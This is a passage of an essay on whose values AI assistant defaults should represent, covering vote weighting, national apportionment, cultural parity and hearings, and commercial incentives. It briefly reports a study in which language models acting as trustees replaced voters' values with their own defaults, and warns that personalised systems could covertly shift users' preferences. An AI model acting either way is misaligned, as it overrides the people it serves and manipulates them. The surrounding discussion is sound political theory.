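With equal votes, leaving wins by 2 to 1. It also wins, by 34 to 27, if votes are weighted by differences in wellbeing. If they are weighted by differences in the square root of wellbeing, which gives priority to the worst-off, staying wins by 3 to 2.

These weights also prevent cycles, because total scores always put the options in a single order. People still need to vote, because a designer may know that frail parents have a lot at stake without knowing which advice they want.

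Angell and Huseby object to the step from plain differences to square roots. That step reverses the result and depends on a view about how much priority the worst-off deserve. People disagree about justice, and democracies exist partly to settle such disagreements. If the designer builds one answer into the weights, voters never get to decide the question. The extra votes also may not promote justice. Badly-off people might use them to elect someone whose policies made them worse off, and the formula would then give them still more votes at the next election.

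They also say Brighouse and Fleurbaey give too little weight to people whom a decision affects greatly but who are already as well off as justice requires. This seems to misread the theorem, in which weight depends on the difference between the two options. Someone whom the decision barely affects therefore gets little weight, unless f is extremely steep.

Angell and Huseby would weight each vote by how much the particular decision affects the voter, and would leave social justice out of the weighting. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals would fail two to one if votes were equal, but with proportional weights they all pass, and each person gets their way on the decision that affects them most.

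This scheme might give rich people more votes, because they own more and so would have more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that losing a large sum need not harm a billionaire as much as losing an important site harms a poor community. They also suggest that autonomy, meaning control over one's own life, matters more for people who have little of it. That view is reasonable, but it again requires a contested judgment about who deserves priority.

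A company that used either scheme would have to estimate millions of people's stakes, which would give it power over the result. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's alternative avoids this problem by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A person with ten votes for ten questions could put six of them on care for parents. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises votes for their own sake, even when one person's life depends on many more decisions than another's. They are right about the ideal, but equal votes or equal budgets are safer as long as the company that writes the defaults would also measure the stakes. The company should depart from equality only where differences in stakes are large and it can defend them in public, for example by giving extra seats to carers and people who need care.

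### What changes when nations send delegates?

If a company draws a random sample from the whole electorate and pools the answers, everyone has the same chance of influencing the result, and each nation's weight is automatically proportional to its population. The company has to decide how much each nation's vote should count only if each nation first forms a single view and sends a delegate to present it.

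Lionel Penrose worked on this problem in 1946, when governments were designing the successor to the League of Nations. If everyone votes yes or no independently, as if by tossing a coin, one person's vote matters only when the rest of the nation is evenly split. The chance of an even split is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so a voter in a nation four times as large is half as likely to be decisive. To compensate, the larger nation's delegate should have only twice the power of the smaller nation's.

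*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) extends the analysis to choices along a scale, such as how strongly an assistant should stress duties to parents. Each delegate takes the position of their nation's median citizen, who has equal numbers of compatriots on either side. The assembly then adopts the middle position among the delegates, counting each by voting weight. For every citizen to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of holding that middle position must be proportional to their nation's population.

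That chance depends on the delegate's weight, but also on how far the national median tends to stray from the centre of world opinion. If opinions follow a bell curve, the variance of a nation's median is approximately

πv / (2n) + h

Here n is the population, v is the variance of individual differences within a nation, and h is the variance of opinion shifts shared by a whole nation. In a large assembly, the fair weight is proportional to n times the square root of this variance.

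If people's opinions are independent, h is zero. Large nations then have stable medians close to the centre, which already gives their delegates an advantage, so the fair weight is proportional only to the square root of n. If national differences matter, h soon outweighs the other term, the advantage disappears, and the fair weight becomes proportional to n.

China has about eighty times as many people as the Netherlands, so under independence its delegate would get about nine times the weight of the Dutch delegate. But even if h were only a millionth of v, the formula would give a ratio of about 77. Opinion on duties to parents clearly divides along national lines, so weights on that question should be close to proportional to population. This result holds for an assembly of many nations. Kurz and colleagues consider it debatable which weights would be fair for two nations of very different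 sizes, because any extra weight for the larger one gives it complete control.

In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) give a different argument for favouring small nations. They assume that the more often people get their way, the less they gain from getting it once more. Proportional weights let citizens of large nations get their way more often. Moving some weight to small nations therefore harms each citizen of a large nation a little and helps each citizen of a small one more. The result is degressive proportionality, in which a larger nation gets at least as much total weight as a smaller one, but no more per head and usually less.

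Their simplest case has two nations, each with citizens who agree with one another on everything. Suppose that the smaller has two million people and the larger three million, that they disagree on half of all questions, and that the benefit of winning grows with the logarithm of how often one wins. Under majority rule, the larger nation gets its way on every question and the smaller on only half. Total benefit is highest when a lottery lets the smaller nation decide 20% of the disputes. The smaller nation then gets its way 60% of the time and the larger 90%. The smaller nation's share of decisions depends heavily on the gap in size. With the other assumptions unchanged, the Netherlands would never get to decide a dispute with China unless the two disagreed on almost 99% of questions.

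Koriyama and colleagues also calculated the best division of the European Parliament's 751 seats among the 27 then-member states. If winning had constant returns, the best weights would be proportional to population, which would give Germany about 126 seats and the Netherlands about 25. With logarithmic benefits the figures are about 109 and 28, and with faster diminishing returns about 97 and 30. If only the least satisfied people counted, every nation would have equal weight. The calculation assumes that nations' opinions are independent. If several nations always agreed, they would count as one nation in the model, with their combined population.

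This is an argument about welfare, and it gives a German citizen less voting weight than a Dutch one. Someone who wants equal control has no reason to accept that difference just because it increases total satisfaction. The argument becomes more persuasive if the small group would otherwise have equal votes but never win.

### What about groups that always lose?

Suppose that an electorate votes on twenty defaults for an AI system, and the same 60% vote against the same 40% each time. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all twenty votes. The minority have cast equal votes on every question, but the system is the same as it would be if they had not voted, so it is hard to believe that they share control of it as equals.

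The best reply is to make influence proportional over the whole series, so that the smaller group decides about eight of the twenty defaults. Lotteries or equal voting budgets could achieve this. With voting budgets, a minority can concentrate its votes on the questions that matter most to it, although a majority that spread its votes cleverly could still win more than its share. Mansbridge's account of aggregation also supports proportional influence. The drawback is that most people would oppose the system's default on those eight questions. This is justified only if the same people would otherwise keep losing, because ordinary majority rule already spreads the wins around when majorities shift from question to question.

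Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention can sometimes protect a minority. If enough of a 60% majority with little at stake abstains, a 40% minority with a lot at stake will win. An open online consultation might protect a minority in the same way, but turnout also depends on free time and internet access, and a full-time carer may be short of both.

Some conflicts disappear if separate electorates can decide for themselves. A joint vote in China and the Netherlands would impose the Chinese view of filial duty on Dutch families, though very few people in China have a stake in the advice those families receive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend local government on similar grounds, which would also support separate national votes on family advice. Rules whose effects cross borders, such as those on helping someone design a pathogen, would still need a shared electorate.

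The same reasoning limits what any electorate may decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see individual rights as an application of their principle, because a person who alone has a stake in a choice should have all the power over it. The vote should therefore set only a default for such choices, which the user can change. A user with no dependants could tell the assistant to ignore family duty when discussing a move abroad. The eldest child's case is harder, because the parents also have a stake. The choice still belongs to the child, but the electorate could require the assistant to mention what the parents stand to lose.

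### Who carries out the result?

Voters cannot foresee every conversation, so someone or something has to apply their decisions to new cases. Political theorists distinguish two ways of doing this. A delegate does what the people they represent would do, while a trustee does what seems best for those people. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his own judgment for their opinion would betray them.

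Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on four language models that are no longer current. GPT-4o wrote profiles of 100 imaginary Americans. As delegates, the four models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how voting yes or no would affect the person in the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

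On policies that divide experts, the models' trustee votes moved towards their default answers, which they gave when they had no voter to represent. When the formula put most weight on the long term, GPT-4o's agreement with its default answers rose from 63% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57% to 72%. Across the models, average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%.

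On policies where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, trustee votes moved towards the experts' position. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of the trustee role. But every model's default on these policies already matched the experts' position, so the models may just have followed their defaults again. Nobody could check whether the trustee votes served the voters' interests either, because the voters were imaginary.

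A model that acts as a trustee can replace the voters' values with values from its training, which would return power to the company that trained it. This is a serious problem for a design based on equal control. The system should therefore act as a delegate on questions of value, but correct factual mistakes and tell the user when it does so. It will still need some judgment when the voters' instructions are vague or conflict, and the voters need a way to overrule that judgment.

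Polling people does not give them an equal say. Suppose a company surveyed a perfectly representative sample of everyone affected and copied the majority's answers into its model. People would have the defaults they wanted but no control over them, because the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers the following year.

To share control, the company would have to bind itself to the result of the vote. The electorate, or a panel it elects, would also need the power to put questions on the agenda, reopen old decisions and dismiss the people who interpret them. If parents found that a default was leaving many of them without care, they could force a new vote, even if the company was happy with the old one.

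## Which design follows if cultures are owed equal respect?

Some people would want representative AI to include different cultures even if doing so didn't improve its answers or change the result of any vote. Suppose an assistant tells the eldest child that people nowadays put their careers first, although "some traditional families" still expect a child to stay. Even if the advice is sound and those families are too few to win a vote on it, they could object that the assistant treats other people's way of life as normal and theirs as a curiosity. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young called this cultural imperialism. A dominant group's outlook is treated as neutral, while other groups' outlooks are ignored or appear only as stereotypes.

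The design depends on whether respect is owed to peoples or to persons. If a people objects that it has a lower standing than other peoples, the natural remedy is parity between groups. But parity does not address a person's objection that a system affects them in ways nobody has justified to them.

### Peoples or persons

In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people's identities depend partly on how others see them, so a demeaning picture of a group can harm its members. He defends a presumption that any culture which has sustained a whole society for a long time has something important to say to everyone. A designer who followed this argument would represent large, long-lived cultures, but not a youth movement. The cultures would have equal weight only at the start, because Taylor thinks nobody can demand a favourable verdict on their culture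 as a right. He considers praise given before any study condescending. His argument therefore supports giving cultures equal attention more clearly than it supports giving them equal votes.

Will Kymlicka's argument in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) starts from what individuals need. He argues that people need a culture to give them meaningful options, and that members of a minority can lose their culture because the majority keeps outvoting them on matters such as language and land. He gives the strongest claims to peoples with their own language, territory and institutions, such as the Québécois, and weaker claims to immigrant groups. On this view, extra weight compensates for a disadvantage, so it should vary with the size of that disadvantage. A designer who followed him might do more for a language with fifty thousand speakers than for Dutch, and nothing extra for Chinese.

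Neither book supports giving each culture one vote. Anyone defending that rule has to believe that peoples are equals in their own right, much as states are in the United Nations General Assembly, where each member has one vote.

### What equality between peoples could require

If cultures are owed equal respect, the simplest design is to give each culture an equal vote. A designer who only wants accuracy can also choose nearly equal weights, because a billion correlated judgments add little information, but would abandon them if one tradition proved more reliable. A designer who regards peoples as equals would keep the votes equal even in that case.

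A guaranteed minimum presence is less demanding. If a panel of 1,000 people were drawn at random from two nations, one with 1.4 billion inhabitants and one with 1 million, the smaller nation would get 0.7 seats on average, and about half of all such panels would include nobody from it. Guaranteeing it ten seats would give it 1% of the panel, which is enough for its members to disagree with one another in front of the others. This rule suits someone who thinks that leaving a people out insults them but outnumbering them does not.

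Young proposed giving oppressed groups a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive rights policy for women and the use of reservation land for Native Americans. A veto has to be narrow to be workable. If each of 100 groups objected independently to 5% of all proposals, only 0.6% of proposals would survive. In a legislature, the old law normally stays in force after a veto, but an assistant that has lost one default still has to tell the eldest child something, so the designer must decide in advance what follows a veto. If one people blocks advice to leave and another blocks advice to stay, setting out both views may be the only option left.

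A group could also have authority over how the system describes it, but not over how it describes others. This rule is partly justified by accuracy. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's contrast between a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid with different meanings. An outsider might correctly report that a daughter sends her parents money every month, but miss whether her neighbours see this as devotion or as an excuse for staying away. The group's authority would have to include a right to refuse. Communications of the ACM's *Global AI Cultures* points out that many Indigenous communities in Latin America and the Pacific might not want companies to train models on their data.

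*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries about culture and AI. In most of the countries, at least 30% said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. Respondents in every country mentioned religion and tradition, including sacred texts and practices. Some named parts of their history, such as slavery in the United States and Hitler in Germany, and one Indonesian thought massacres should not be shown. But Indonesians who survived a massacre may want it shown. A group's authority to keep something out of AI tools is therefore much easier to defend for its rituals than for its history, which often involves people it has harmed.

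Finally, the system could show several views without ranking them. This is a form of Overton pluralism, but it conflicts with Sorensen and colleagues' suggestion that a model should state how much support each view has. Ordering views by the number of people who hold them would put small peoples at the bottom of every list, so a designer who wanted parity would vary the order and give the figures only on request. If there were too many views to read, the system could start with the traditions of the family concerned. It could still correct factual errors. A view that some peoples are inferior would have no claim to equal treatment, since it denies the equality on which that claim rests.

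### Power-sharing as a model

Political scientist Arend Lijphart studied how divided countries combine such rules. One of his main cases was the Netherlands in the mid-twentieth century, when Catholics, Protestants and secular groups had separate schools, unions and broadcasters. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he identified four devices for sharing power, which can be adapted fairly easily for an AI assistant.

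| Device | In government | For an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand coalition | Leaders of all the main groups govern together | Every group has members on the council that sets defaults |
| Mutual veto | A group can block decisions on its vital interests | A group can block defaults on matters central to it |
| Proportionality | Groups receive posts and public money according to their size | Seats and research budgets follow population |
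| Segmental autonomy | Each group runs its own affairs, such as schools | Each group sets the defaults for its own members |

Lijphart's usual standard for seats is proportionality. He treats parity as a variation that gives small groups more protection. In Belgium, for example, Dutch and French speakers have equal numbers of cabinet ministers, not counting the prime minister, although Dutch speakers outnumber French speakers. Someone who adopts his whole model would therefore rely mostly on the veto and autonomy to protect small peoples.

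Autonomy suits software because an assistant can have many defaults at once, while a country can have only one foreign policy. But someone has to decide who belongs to which group. If an eldest child grew up in Rotterdam and their parents in Shanghai, there is a case for both the Dutch default and the Chinese one. The assistant could ask which tradition the user wants it to consider, but it should not guess from a surname.

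### Two failures of parity

If each nation has one vote, a person in a nation of 1 million has 1,400 times as much say as a person in a nation of 1.4 billion. If two nations of 1 million vote against one of 1.4 billion, and each nation's vote follows the majority at home, just over a million people can set the default for 1.402 billion.

Penrose's measure, which treats votes as coin tosses, puts the gap at only about 37 to 1, the square root of 1,400. But opinion on filial duty follows national lines, so the gap on that question is closer to 1,400 to 1.

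A defender of parity can reply that this comparison assumes the unit to be counted is the person rather than the culture. At a meeting where each household has one vote, a family of eight has no complaint against a family of two. The reply is consistent but would persuade few people in the larger nation, who also think they deserve respect as individuals. The guaranteed minimum is easier to justify to them because it creates a smaller disparity than parity does. If the small nation gets ten of 1,000 seats, a person there counts about 14 times as much as a person in the large nation.

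The other failure is that a culture can gain weight by dividing. In the World Values Survey, 98% of respondents in China, 48% in Germany and 12% in the Netherlands accepted a duty to parents. With equal weights, these figures average about 53%. Now suppose that the Frisians, who have their own language and live mainly in the north of the Netherlands, count as a separate people and answer exactly as other Dutch people do. The average falls to 42.5%, turning a majority into a minority even though nobody has changed their mind. If China were instead counted as two peoples with the same answers, the average would rise to 64%.

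In general, if one of k cultures divides into m parts, its combined share of the votes rises from 1/k to

m / (k + m − 1)

If each culture gets one vote, a culture that splits in two doubles its weight relative to every other culture. If one of ten cultures split into ten, its parts would together hold 10 of the 19 votes, a majority. Cultures that merged would lose weight in the same way.

A designer could fix the list of cultures permanently, but this excludes anyone not on it. Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves the three places in its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for the presidency, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. Alternatively, groups within a larger culture could share a single vote, so that the Frisians and the other Dutch had one between them. The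 result would then depend on which groups the designer regards as wholes. A designer who wants accuracy can merge groups whose judgments always agree, but equal respect gives no such reason to merge them, because they are still separate peoples.

### What counts as a culture?

Parity requires a complete list of cultures, and there is no agreed way to make one. *Global AI Cultures* quotes the critic Raymond Williams, who recognized the cultures of social and economic groups within a nation as well as national cultures. Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every scale. A researcher who narrows a study from China to one province, and then to one village, will find real differences at each step.

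Asking people directly doesn't settle the matter either. Van Liemt and colleagues asked respondents to choose from 19 identities the three they considered most important when thinking about culture. Four of the countries illustrate how far the answers diverge.

| Country | Religion or tradition | Nationality | Ethnicity or tribe | Education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 60% | 27% | 70% | 13% |
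| Indonesia | 68% | 42% | 74% | 11% |
| Mexico | 51% | 48% | 26% | 42% |
| Italy | 32% | 30% | 12% | 60% |

These samples are limited. The Nigerian respondents answered in English and were all under 35, and the high Italian figure for education may be partly because the Italian word *cultura* also means learning. The difference between Nigeria and Mexico is still too large to dismiss. One vote per nation would fit the way many Mexicans understand their culture, but it would merge Yoruba and Igbo people into a unit that only 27% of the Nigerian respondents chose.

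Orlowski and colleagues recommend that developers define a specific cultural context for each application and stop trying to represent culture as a whole. This advice suits a tool for hospitals in Singapore, but it does not help allocate votes on a worldwide default, because a designer cannot give each culture an equal share without knowing how many there are. Orlowski and colleagues also argue that users find the cultural meaning in an answer, so an answer can be culturally aligned only within a particular conversation. If so, it makes more sense to ask whether the system treats each user with respect than whether it represents the right number of cultures.

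### A hearing instead of a vote

Respect may not require equal votes. A judge can respect both sides in a lawsuit by listening to them and explaining the verdict, without giving either a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply a similar idea to AI in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They note that many arguments for public participation rely on it producing better outcomes, so those arguments fail if another method produces equally good ones. On their relational view, a procedure also matters because it is a way for people to relate to each other as equals.

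Meyerson and Mackenzie's first argument draws on research into courts and other authorities. They argue that a judge who listens with respect shows people that they have standing in their community and supports their self-respect. In experiments, people were more satisfied with a result when the process seemed fair, even if the result went against them. Voice and benevolence matter in particular. Voice is the opportunity to state one's case, during the procedure or after the decision. Benevolence means that the decision maker is willing to consider people's needs and makes that willingness clear.

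In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The algorithm seemed fairer to participants after they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, but not after they were told how it worked. Even so, 80% of the groups kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman attribute the increase in perceived fairness to voice and benevolence, but admit that participants may simply have discovered that the original division was already the best available.

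Martin and Waldman found in 2022 that people regarded an algorithm's decision as illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, even when the outcome was good. When the grounds were acceptable, people saw decisions with good outcomes as more legitimate than those with bad outcomes. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may dislike bad grounds only because they expect such grounds to lead to more mistakes later.

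This evidence is about how fair a process seems to individuals. Perceived fairness is not a sufficient standard, because a company could make people feel heard and then ignore everything they said. The second argument is stronger on this point. It relies on Young's idea of domination, in which some people set the conditions under which others act, and the others have no comparable power over them. Wielinga and Buijsman think that search engines, social media feeds and systems for detecting benefit fraud can dominate people in this way. The remedy is representation that has a real effect, especially for oppressed groups. Wielinga and Buijsman doubt that majority voting is enough, because a majority can decide what is good for a minority without listening to it.

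They also don't think ordinary legislation makes such participation unnecessary. A democratic law might require watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, but that wouldn't mean voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI.

For cultures, this would mean that each group states its case and gets a reasoned answer. A speaker for 1 million people could argue as fully as a speaker for 1.4 billion without outvoting anyone. A culture that split in two would gain a second speaker but no extra votes, and the second speaker would be useful if the two had different things to say. The weakness is that Wielinga and Buijsman require "due weight" for each group's perspective without specifying how much weight is due. At a minimum, the company should publish what each group asked for, what the company decided and why. If years of hearings never changed a default, the groups would have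 good reason to doubt that the company was considering their arguments.

Hearings can also exploit the people they are supposed to serve. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus compares some requests for marginalised people's knowledge to expecting wheelchair users to become architects to make buildings accessible. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, recording their contributions so that others can check whether those contributions had any effect, and letting participants choose which issues to discuss. They also prefer to involve people in governing a system rather than designing it, because governance gives participants more control and requires them to do less work for the company.

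### Justifying the system to each person

If respect is owed to persons, giving their culture a fair hearing may still not give them a reason to accept how the system treats them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

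Gabriel and Keeling reject two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system works in many settings and affects several parties. For example, if the eldest child's assistant encourages the move, it could help the child and harm the parents. They also think both targets are justified in the wrong way, without taking seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about value. They conclude that a system should follow principles that come from a fair process. They expect such principles to be more complete, to allow for differences between contexts and to reveal kinds of misalignment that people have overlooked.

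*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says the purpose of such principles is to map the proper scope of each party's claims. In the example, the child might have a claim to frank advice and to the final decision. The parents might have a claim that the assistant mention what they stand to lose, but nobody has a claim that their own culture's answer should win.

Claims also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk building on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Equal respect for people, whichever cultures they belong to, is then compatible with giving their claims very unequal weight, as it is when Brighouse and Fleurbaey weight votes by stakes.

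One candidate for a fair process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to AI. People behind the veil choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so they cannot favour themselves. The result depends on who is behind it. A person who did not know which culture they would be born into would want protection in case it was small, but would have no reason to give each member of a small nation 1,400 times the weight of someone in a large one. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls put representatives of whole peoples behind the veil and hid from them how large their populations were. These representatives would have good reason to insist on equality between peoples. A designer therefore has to decide whether persons or peoples deserve equal respect before using the veil, and cannot use it to settle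 that question.

It also matters whether the justification is real or imagined. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone and giving reasons to the people affected, who can answer back. A recent proposal would have a model anticipate those people's objections, but current simulations fall short on contested ethical questions. A developer who asks a model what Chinese parents would say has justified the system only to parents the model invented. Simulated objections can help developers prepare for a consultation but can't replace it.

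A fair process would not solve every problem. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates three sources of misalignment: whose interests count, whether the training objective captures what people intended, and whether people can see what the system does. Success with one does not guarantee success with the others. Even if everyone agreed that the assistant should mention what parents stand to lose, it might leave this out if its training rewarded short answers. The parents, who never see the conversation, could not complain.

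The process may be the hardest part to justify. According to MINT, a philosophy research group, its members Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles all fail to make morally controversial outputs legitimate enough. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal is meant to fill this gap, but people who disagree about filial duty may also disagree about whether parents should speak for their adult children. In that case, a process that hears everyone separately already favours one side. The designer can defend that choice on the grounds of equal respect for persons, but this will not satisfy people who think that families or peoples come first.

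### Who speaks for a culture?

Wielinga and Buijsman draw on Hanna Pitkin's classic work to list three ways of judging representatives: whether the people they represent accept them, whether they resemble those people, and whether they advance those people's interests. A representative can pass one test and fail another. Elections tend to produce representatives whom people accept, while lotteries tend to produce ones who resemble them. A company that wants a quick answer will probably turn to a government, a religious authority or an association that already claims to speak for the group, and such bodies may do badly on all three tests.

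A cultural group often has no single position. When van Liemt and colleagues asked people in India whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI, 39% said yes, 39% said no and most of the rest were unsure. Anyone exercising a veto on India's behalf would overrule a large part of the country, whichever way they decided. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that alignment can hide such disagreement behind an artificial consensus.

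The people most at risk are minorities within the group. In many societies, daughters and daughters-in-law do much of the work of caring for the old, while the elders who would speak for the tradition receive that care. If the elders controlled how the assistant described filial duty, equal respect for the culture could mean less respect for these women. The United States Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, who gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but denied it to the children of women who did. In 1978 the Court declined to overturn the rule, largely out of respect for the Pueblo's self-government.

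Kymlicka supports many external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, but generally opposes internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. Under this distinction, a people could stop an assistant from mocking its rituals, but could not make the assistant hide from the people's own members that some of them reject those rituals. The distinction is harder to apply in practice because a single description of a culture reaches both outsiders and members. Someone who believes that peoples come first could also reply that outsiders should not decide which internal rules are acceptable.

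The reply is weaker if cultures deserve respect because of what they mean to their members, as both Taylor and Kymlicka hold, because members who dissent have the same claim as the rest. Gabriel argues elsewhere that justice can require AI systems to support citizens' rights and to pay particular attention to the worst-off members of society, and some of those people will belong to groups whose leaders are satisfied.

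A design that takes this seriously would reserve places for dissenters in each group's delegation and accept anonymous contributions from people who would be in danger if they spoke openly. It would also describe each tradition along with its internal arguments. A daughter who asks whether she may leave her parents could then learn both what the elders of her community would say and how other members have defended leaving.

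## Which design follows if the aim is to serve customers?

A company acting for commercial reasons would want its assistant to give that daughter whichever answer keeps her as a customer. The assistant might describe both the elders' view and the dissenters', or only the one she prefers, depending on which earns the company more. The unit of representation is whoever brings in money: a subscriber, a user whom advertisers want to reach, or an organisation that buys the assistant for its staff.

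### How much each customer counts

The company's objective is to choose the design d with the highest profit:

profit(d) = Σ r(i) · s(i, d) − C(d)

Here r(i) is the yearly revenue from customer i, s(i, d) is the probability that this customer stays under design d, and C(d) is the cost of the design. The sum also includes potential customers, for whom s is the probability that they join.

Now suppose that a small change to the design alters customer i's satisfaction by Δu(i) points. Let m(i) be the customer's readiness to leave, measured as the rise in their probability of staying for each extra point of satisfaction. Then

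change in profit ≈ Σ r(i) · m(i) · Δu(i) − change in cost

A customer's weight is therefore revenue multiplied by readiness to leave. User share is only an approximation to this, and it is exact when revenue and readiness to leave are equal across groups. In this invented example they are not:

| | Captive group | Mobile group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly revenue per user | $100 | $100 |
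| Rise in chance of staying, per point of satisfaction | 0.1 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Revenue gained, per point of satisfaction | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of users | 90% | 10% |
| Share of commercial weight | 23% | 77% |

The larger group might be captive because only one assistant handles its language well. Suppose it wants the default to stress duties to parents, while the mobile group wants it to stress careers. If a move towards duty pleases each captive user by one point and annoys each mobile user by one point, the company loses $210,000 a year. It should follow a tenth of its users against the other nine-tenths. If a rival then launched a good assistant in the captive group's language, and readiness to leave rose to one percentage point, that group's weight would jump to $900,000 although nobody's values had changed. (These weights hold only for small changes.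 A default that insulted captive users might drive many of them away.)

In *Multidimensional Product Design*, Veiga and Weyl (2012) analyse a monopoly health insurer that chooses how much to cover. To maximise welfare, the insurer would consider what extra coverage is worth to everyone it insures. A profit-maximising insurer considers only what it is worth to marginal customers, those on the verge of dropping out, because their reaction determines how far it can raise the premium. Michael Spence made that point in 1975. Veiga and Weyl add that marginal customers differ in how valuable they are to the firm, so the firm favours features that attract the valuable ones.

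Multiplying a group's average revenue by its average readiness to leave can therefore give the wrong weight. If half the group pay $150 with a readiness of 5 percentage points, and the other half pay $50 with a readiness of 1 point, multiplying the averages gives a weight of $3 per user. The correct weight is $4, because the users who pay more are also readier to leave.

### When a separate default pays

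A compromise between the two groups would leave both less satisfied than a default of their own, and software can easily have two defaults. The company should build a separate one for a group of n similar customers if the added revenue exceeds the added cost F:

n · r · (s under their own default − s under the shared one) > F

Suppose that the shared default follows the mobile group's preferences and leaves captive users two points less satisfied than their own default would. A separate default for captive users would bring in $180,000 a year. If researching, testing and maintaining it costs $100,000 a year, the company should build it. A group with the same revenue per head and readiness to leave would need at least 500,000 members to justify that cost, so smaller groups would be left with a default chosen to suit other users.

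The economist Joel Waldfogel calls this kind of result the tyranny of the market. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he thinks it arises whenever production has substantial fixed costs and groups of consumers want different things. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) gives an example in which a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500 each buy only products aimed at their own group. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, and each further product adds half as many buyers as the one before. Each product costs 100 to supply, each buyer pays 1, and products for the same group split its buyers equally. Firms keep entering until another product would lose money, which gives the majority four products and the minority one.

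Even a planner who cared equally about everyone would supply fewer products for a smaller group, so having fewer need not be a sign of bias. The bias is that the majority gets a fourth product, which attracts only 31 new buyers, when a second product for the minority would have attracted 62 or 63 for the same cost.

Competition causes this imbalance, because the fourth firm earns most of its money by taking buyers from the other three. A single company that owned all the products would offer only two for the majority and one for the minority, and the last product for each group would attract 125 new buyers. So one AI company that sets many defaults may neglect small cultures less than many competing companies would, because the competitors would all tune their assistants for the same rich market.

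Berry and colleagues also estimated the size of the bias in American radio in 2005. A planner would have chosen that pattern of stations only by giving white listeners two to three times the weight of black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners one and a half to two times the weight of Hispanic ones. In their model, fixed costs and different tastes together produce the bias, even without prejudice. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of Waldfogel's book on the subject, rejects his pessimism and points to satellite and internet radio, which reach listeners whom local stations ignore. This is a good reply wherever technology lowers fixed costs, as AI may do.

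### A default for each person

Personalisation goes further by fitting the default to each user, and it can be cheap. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a system that uses a single graphics processor to run thousands of adapters, which are small add-ons that change how a model behaves. A company can also just put a user's stated preferences into the text that the model reads before it answers.

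Gârbacea's case for personalisation is about the welfare of users. Training on pooled preferences fits a model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and someone whose tastes are unusual in several ways gets a poor fit on all of them. Personalisation would help such users without making the service worse for anyone else. It would also let people define their own values instead of imposing the norms of English-speaking, Western, educated people on everyone else. Gârbacea reports gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. This is decent evidence that personalisation helps a model match someone's writing or tastes, but little evidence that it improves advice on ageing parents.

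Unlike the commercial argument, the welfare argument doesn't depend on revenue. Gârbacea responds to the objection that most users are already satisfied by noting that they may not know how much better a personalised system could be. Improving their service would then benefit them, but it may earn the company nothing, because users who don't know what they are missing have no reason to leave. Users who can't leave also have a full claim to better service on welfare grounds, but the company has almost no commercial reason to provide it.

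The welfare and profit arguments conflict directly over changing what users want. Gârbacea warns that a personalised system could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially valuable directions while seeming to serve them. This is a danger on the welfare argument, but a company that cared only about the profit formula would do it if doing so raised revenue and did not drive people away.

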